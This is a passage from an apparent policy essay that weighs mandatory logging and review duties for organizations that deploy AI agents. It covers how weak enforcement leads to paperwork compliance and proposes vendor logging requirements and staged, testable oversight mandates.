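Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that organizations will not build enough capacity without it. A deployer saves money by skipping review, while customers and job applicants bear much of the harm. In Britain, only a quarter of businesses have a formal plan for responding to security incidents. A mandate also gives vendors a reason to build better logs, because customers will choose products that help them comply with the law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that regulators in different countries are converging on automatic, tamper-evident records complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

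Even the official who replaced the US logging mandate credited it with improving agencies' basic capabilities, which gives this argument some support. But the agencies might have improved anyway after the SolarWinds attack, and there is no comparison group because every agency received the same order at the same time.

Opponents reply that organizations that can't meet a duty will produce paperwork instead, such as approvals from supervisors who haven't read the requests. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging duty in the AI Act and still fail to support oversight. Six months of refund entries that don't name an approver would be an example. Memorial Healthcare System went years without meeting its legal duty to review access records, so even a clear duty may achieve little until someone enforces it.

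Vendors can use software to meet a duty to record what agents do, and once they have built it, each extra customer costs them little. A duty to review those actions takes staff time at every deployer, so it is much more likely to result in staff approving actions without properly checking them. It therefore makes sense to require complete records from vendors first, and to require deployers to review only the actions that could do serious harm.

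Legislators can also require deployers to demonstrate a result, which is harder to do with paperwork alone. A retailer can satisfy a duty to keep logs by storing files that nobody opens. If it had to show an inspector within an hour who approved a particular refund, it would need usable records. If regulators introduced such a duty for some groups of deployers a year before others, they could compare how quickly each group found planted errors and learn whether the duty had increased deployers' capacity to oversee their agents.
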